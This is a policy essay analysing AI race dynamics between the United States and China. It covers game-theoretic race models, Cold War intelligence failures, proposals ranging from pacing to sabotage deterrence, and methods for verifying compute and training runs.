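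The best-known model of safety in an AI race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Every team in this model is already racing and chooses only how careful to be. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of a disaster for everyone.

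A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. For n teams, the levels are as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

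- **Nobody knows any team's skill, including their own:** every team chooses µ ÷ (en).
- **Each team knows only its own skill, x:** it chooses x ÷ (en − e + 1).
- **Every team knows everyone's skill:** the leader chooses its lead over the second team, divided by e.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
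| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |

In the first row, more information makes the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own skill, only a weak team takes large risks, and it usually loses to a stronger and more careful one. When teams also know each other's skill, even a strong leader takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. But in the last row, where skill matters little and rivals are less hostile, full information is safer than knowing only one's own skill. The popular summary of the paper, that knowledge increases danger, is therefore too simple.

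*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, luck also matters, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, which in one example means above 6. At 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead has about a 65 percent chance of winning. When decisiveness is lower, states often learn that they are far apart and compete less, and even close rivals gain little by cutting corners.

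Four historical cases illustrate this. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons but know they are far behind have chosen not to try. South Africa built its bombs secretly, so its rivals didn't race to match it. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

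The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases show that its predictions are plausible but don't test them. The missile case involved deception as well as secrecy. In AI, the release of DeepSeek's R1 surprised Americans much as Sputnik had.

### Capability and intention

These models offer little insight into how doubt about China's aims would affect a race. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that everyone knows how hostile the rivals are, and vary only what the rivals know about capability. Abraham and colleagues assume no doubt about hostility or capability.

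In the assurance game, doubt about intention changes p, the chance that the rival races, while doubt about capability mainly changes the payoffs. Suppose America is confident that China couldn't get far ahead even if it raced alone. Being the only one to hold back might then be worth 1 to America instead of 0, which would raise the threshold for p from one third to one half. America could then hold back despite more doubt about China's aims, because wrongly trusting China would do less harm.

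The effect of more information therefore depends on what it is about. If two governments that would each hold back if the other did learn each other's true aims, they can stop racing. If two rivals each think they are well ahead and then learn that they are almost level, they may start cutting corners. Inspecting a training site could have both effects, because it could show that a government was keeping its promises and also how close its engineers were to the frontier.

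Outsiders often have to judge China's aims and its capabilities from the same evidence, such as the late release of a Chinese model. Americans who mistake a chip shortage for restraint will trust Beijing too much, but if they attribute the delay only to a shortage, they may not notice that Beijing would have agreed to hold back.

### Do the models fit the United States and China?

Companies rather than states make most decisions about frontier training. American developers compete with one another, so some would probably keep racing even if they knew that China had stopped. More competitors also make restraint harder. Suppose a company has the original payoffs and four rivals, and would be left behind if any of them raced. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of racing, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent, just above the threshold. A government that could restrain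 all its companies would bring the situation closer to the two-player game. Beijing has more power to do this than Washington, but hasn't used it to slow frontier training.

Companies can also choose a middle course between racing and holding back, such as a short delay. Anthropic's delay to its next frontier model, for example, didn't depend on any Chinese promise. A short delay sets a company back much less than staying out of the race, so the company may accept it despite doubts about China's aims that would rule out a longer one.

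The two countries may also be racing toward different goals. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their payoffs combine developing AGI with spreading its use, and that China may care more about the second. An American analyst might estimate a 50 percent chance that China is racing, but attribute half of that to a race only to put AI into factories and homes. That would leave a 25 percent chance of a race to the frontier, below the one-third threshold. If China later used its chips and engineers for frontier training, the analyst would have to raise that estimate.

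Most of the models also assume that the rivals start out equal, although the United States has far more compute. In RAND's model, with a shared cost of 3, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points. If one country were so far ahead that accelerating raised either side's chance by only 10 points, the threshold would rise from 33 to 73 percent. The small gap between Chinese and American AI models suggests that the United States may not be that far ahead.

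Hostility also affects how a trailing state behaves. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing state that faces a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a larger gap makes a race more dangerous when the rivals are very hostile. An American lead would therefore be less reassuring if Beijing thought losing would be a disaster.

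Finally, a lead may not last long enough to use. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could quickly erase an advantage in AI. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If these limits halved the difference between coming first and second in the RAND example, from 8 to 4, the threshold would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

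The main objection is that AI could soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of even a few months would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good reason not to race, but it would persuade only a government that doubted it could keep control.

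## What should other governments do while they cannot tell?

A government that can't tell whether China is racing could start an unnecessary race by wrongly assuming that it is, or fall behind by wrongly assuming that it isn't. Governments have made both mistakes before, most famously during the Cold War.

### The missile gap and the secret germ programme

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts expected it to build long-range missiles quickly. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* forecast 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and Air Force intelligence leaned toward the top of that range. The Soviets actually had about 4 in 1961. A later estimate, also published by the department, put Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, so the forecast was roughly three years early.

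The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) blamed the alarm partly on the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and partly on people who compared what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States had already planned. British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of Soviet long-range missiles, so assumptions mattered as well as evidence. Aerial and satellite photographs eventually corrected the error, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. But in March 1961, before the photographs had settled the matter, President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up two missile programmes.

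The parallel with China is imperfect because Soviet leaders had not renounced missiles. Their first model was clumsy, so they built few and waited for a better one, while Khrushchev boasted of far more. The Americans mistook this slow start for a rapid buildup, partly because Khrushchev wanted them to.

The opposite error lasted longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. The American government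 suspected a violation but couldn't prove one. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to it in 1992.

The convention included no inspections, and satellite photographs were little help, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war, so the mistake harmed other countries less than it might have.

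Photographs corrected the missile estimates within about four years, while the germ programme stayed hidden for most of two decades. AI resembles both cases, because a very large data centre is as easy to see from above as a missile site, but the work inside is as hard to identify as the work in a vaccine plant.

### Who gains from an alarming estimate?

The Air Force, which leaned toward the highest missile numbers, would also operate most of the new American missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Snyder, who studied groups that exaggerated foreign threats. These groups had a stake in competitive policies, and they were hard to contradict because they had information that outsiders lacked.

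AI companies fit this description. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July 2026, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic can see who queries its models, which few others can, and it would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says politicians also benefit from talk of a race, because it is a simple story to tell.

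People with a stake in an estimate can still be right, as those who suspected the Soviet Union of making germ weapons were. Some also benefit from a reassuring estimate, as Nvidia does, because it loses sales when Washington sees China as a threat. A government therefore needs analysts who can examine a company's raw evidence and don't profit from what they conclude.

### Racing to negotiate from strength

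Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He argued that it could then use part of its lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, and could negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

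The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 shares his aim of winning but does not include his plan to trade some of the lead for an agreement. It calls for fewer regulations, more data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing rests on four assumptions:

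- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- A rival is already racing or soon will be.

Supporters add that safety researchers need the most capable models to study and work with, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. This is a serious point, because experimental results from weak models may not hold for much stronger ones.

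Rendall and colleagues criticize the later stages of Aschenbrenner's plan. They argue that it works only if China doesn't attack while the United States pulls ahead, and if China then accepts American terms or the United States can disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States must also choose to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. They warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

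Abiri doubts that a lead would last long enough to be useful. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, though that comparison covers only released models. If China can copy a method within months, the United States would have little time to work on safety.

In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), a critic of the race story asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. While China's aims are unknown, that reaction is the greatest weakness of a plan to seek such an advantage, because if the United States races, it could push a restrained China into racing too.

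### Pacing within a lead

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes three steps for slowing down without giving up the lead. Companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, democratic countries agree on limits, and their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

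In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He answers the worry about China by arguing that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also supports three bills in Congress, including a Chip Security bill and an AI Overwatch bill.

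The most specific precaution is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these waits would achieve if companies applied them to every improvement.

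| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are midpoints of very wide ranges. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

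If the American lead is six months and only American companies obey the longer wait, they would reach automated AI research about two months later, by Lifland's estimate, and still lead by about four. Chinese companies that depend on distillation might slow down too. The United States could therefore accept the wait and stay ahead even if China were a committed racer, but several such waits in a row would use up its lead.

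Critics disagree about which way the plan errs. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it gives away too much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed new rules for everyone. That is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules.

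Lifland himself objects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing.

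The pause would also test China's intentions, which is its main attraction while those intentions are unknown. But if China is racing, it would gain by prolonging the talks while it caught up. Washington would therefore need a deadline and some way to see what Chinese laboratories were doing in the meantime.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Each country would expect this and hold back. The three argue that such threats would cost less than a race and be more likely to work.

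The proposal has a real advantage here because Washington would respond to what a Chinese system could do, and so wouldn't need to know why China was building it. But Washington would have to know the system's capabilities accurately and in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a government fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival's most advanced training run is there.

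Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that deterrence works only if leaders already believe superintelligence is dangerous or decisive. A leader who thought it was science fiction wouldn't understand why a rival was threatening his data centres. Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missiles as the only option. Research on better algorithms would also continue, because it doesn't need a large site that a rival could attack. They conclude that deterrence could buy time but probably couldn't stop AI progress permanently. They don't reject it, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause one.

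### Holding back, alone or together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather that nobody raced. They think a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no such certainty exists. As evidence that no race to AGI was under way in 2025, they cite low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download.

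Some of this evidence is weaker now that China has restricted travel by leading AI staff. The main objection is that a China committed to racing would respond to American restraint by overtaking the United States.

Rendall and colleagues suggest safety measures that don't depend on Chinese goodwill. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. One difficulty is that AI safety methods can also improve products. Training models on human feedback, for example, made chatbots better behaved and much more useful.

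Governments could go further and agree to verified mutual restraint. They could agree not to build AGI until they knew how to control it or, more modestly, to test advanced models in the same way. Verification would show whether each side was complying, and penalties would leave a cheater worse off than if it had complied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Cold War agreements to show that rivals can cooperate, but they admit there are few concrete ideas for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. Rendall and colleagues question whether either country would accept enough monitoring.

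### What Chinese officials and experts propose

Chinese officials mostly propose new international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese proposals also give the United Nations a central role and promise developing countries more access to AI, and officials want an end to American chip controls. These proposals would give China more influence over international rules, but none would limit training or let foreigners into a Chinese training site.

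Some Chinese experts have gone further. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese researchers met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds, as a first step toward verification. In the December 2026 debate, Gong Ke proposed safety checks like those in civil aviation, and Gao Wen accepted limits on systems that can change their own objectives.

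Foreign officials can ask about these ideas. For example, a proposal to register large training runs would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as an American trick if foreign officials pointed out that leading Chinese scientists had already signed it.

### The proposals compared

The table adds a third possibility to the committed racer and the conditional restrainer of the earlier models, which is that Beijing hasn't decided.

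| Proposal | China is a committed racer | China is a conditional restrainer | China is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, then negotiate | May preserve the American lead, with less care over safety | Starts an avoidable race | Pushes Beijing toward racing |
| Pace within the lead (Amodei) | Affordable if the delay is much shorter than the lead | Helps, but chip controls feed distrust | Buys time, with a mixed message |
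| Threaten sabotage | May delay both countries, with a risk of war | Threatens a country that would have held back anyway | May deter Beijing, or lead it to hide its sites |
| Hold back and put safety first | China may overtake | May be enough, if Beijing can see it | Reduces the pressure to race |
| Mutual restraint with verification | China refuses, or cheats if it can hide a site | Best outcome | Gives Beijing a reason to choose restraint |
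| Chinese official proposals | Costs China almost nothing | Useful contact, little reassurance | Keeps talks open |

No proposal does well in every column. Verified restraint comes closest, because other governments would at least learn something from a racing country's refusal or obstruction. Its value depends on what inspectors could find.

### What verification could check

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and we can roughly estimate how many. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a rule President Trump revoked in 2025. An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice.

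| H200 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 months |
| 760 (the new American licensing threshold) | More than 10 years |

A developer in a hurry therefore needs a large cluster, or several linked ones. Inspectors could look for one in three ways.

Only a few factories in the world make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory, then visit data centres to check that the chip is where its owner says it is. This would work much better for future chips than for those already in China, because there is no reliable record of the ones that were smuggled in. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

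A trusted computer could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. But Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible tracking devices in its chips, so both governments would have to examine the design before either trusted it.

A cluster of 100,000 H200s would use very roughly 100 to 150 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and sometimes the heat, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. That difference is also becoming less clear, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers during training.

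Inspectors could ask a developer to keep a detailed log of a training run, with regular snapshots of the model. They would then repeat a few randomly chosen steps on their own computers and check that the results matched. In principle, this could confirm the size of the run without revealing the whole model. However, there is no public example of this on a frontier cluster, and a log wouldn't cover chips the developer hasn't declared.

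Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. The 100,000 H200s in the example amount to about 4.5 percent of China's official total compute, if officials count at the same precision. Inspectors could account for 95 percent of the country's compute and still miss enough for such a run. As algorithms improve, the same run would also need fewer chips. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, about 11,000 chips would be enough after two years. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so verification by counting chips may work for only a limited time.

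Inspectors could learn more from people. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which no satellite could have shown. But Beijing has not invited anyone in, as Anthropic did with METR. Whistleblowers like Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet germ programme, may be the best substitute, though China's travel limits make it harder for AI staff to leave.

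Current methods could probably reveal a single huge new site and give a rough count of its chips. They couldn't show what the site was training, or rule out a secret training run spread across many ordinary data centres. A treaty that relied on these methods could reasonably limit the largest sites, but it couldn't reasonably ban AGI research.

### Steps that pay whatever China wants

Some measures are worth taking before anyone knows more.

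| Step | Benefit if China is racing | Benefit if China would hold back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI models from theft | Preserves the lead | Makes restraint safer to try | Engineers' time and slower work |
| Study AI safety and share selected results | Makes a Chinese accident less likely | Shows goodwill | Some results improve rival products |
| Develop verification tools | Finds hidden work sooner | Makes an agreement possible | Money, and some exposure of a country's own sites |
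| Employ independent analysts of Chinese AI | Gives earlier warning | Prevents false alarms | Salaries and years of language training |
| Exchange warnings and testing methods | Reduces accidental crises | Builds working contacts | May reveal what a new model can do |
| Require short waits and outside evaluators | Catches dangerous models | Makes restraint visible | Weeks of lead and some commercial secrecy |

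If Beijing is undecided, these steps give it little new reason to race and leave other governments better prepared if it does. Several of the steps have begun, including the incident channel and Anthropic's security fixes.

Work on verification should start early, because the tools will take years to build and nobody can sign a treaty that depends on them until they exist. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a dedicated verification project even inside an American government programme to build AGI. She also wants a unit that tracks rivals' progress and prepares responses to events such as the theft of a model or a rival building AGI. Her reason is that leaders should be able to abandon a race if they learn they can't win it safely.

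Chip controls are missing from the table because they don't help in every case. They deprive China of compute, which helps if it is committed to racing, but they deepen its distrust if it would restrain AI as long as others did. A government can still decide that they are worth using, but it would be betting that China is racing or will be.

Countries without frontier developers can't set the pace of AI development, but they can take most of these steps. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, so they could insist on better records of where chips go. Singapore and Malaysia host large data centres, so American and Chinese engineers could test inspection methods there, at a site that belongs to neither government. The host government would have to persuade the data centres' customers to accept the intrusion, and might have to pay them.
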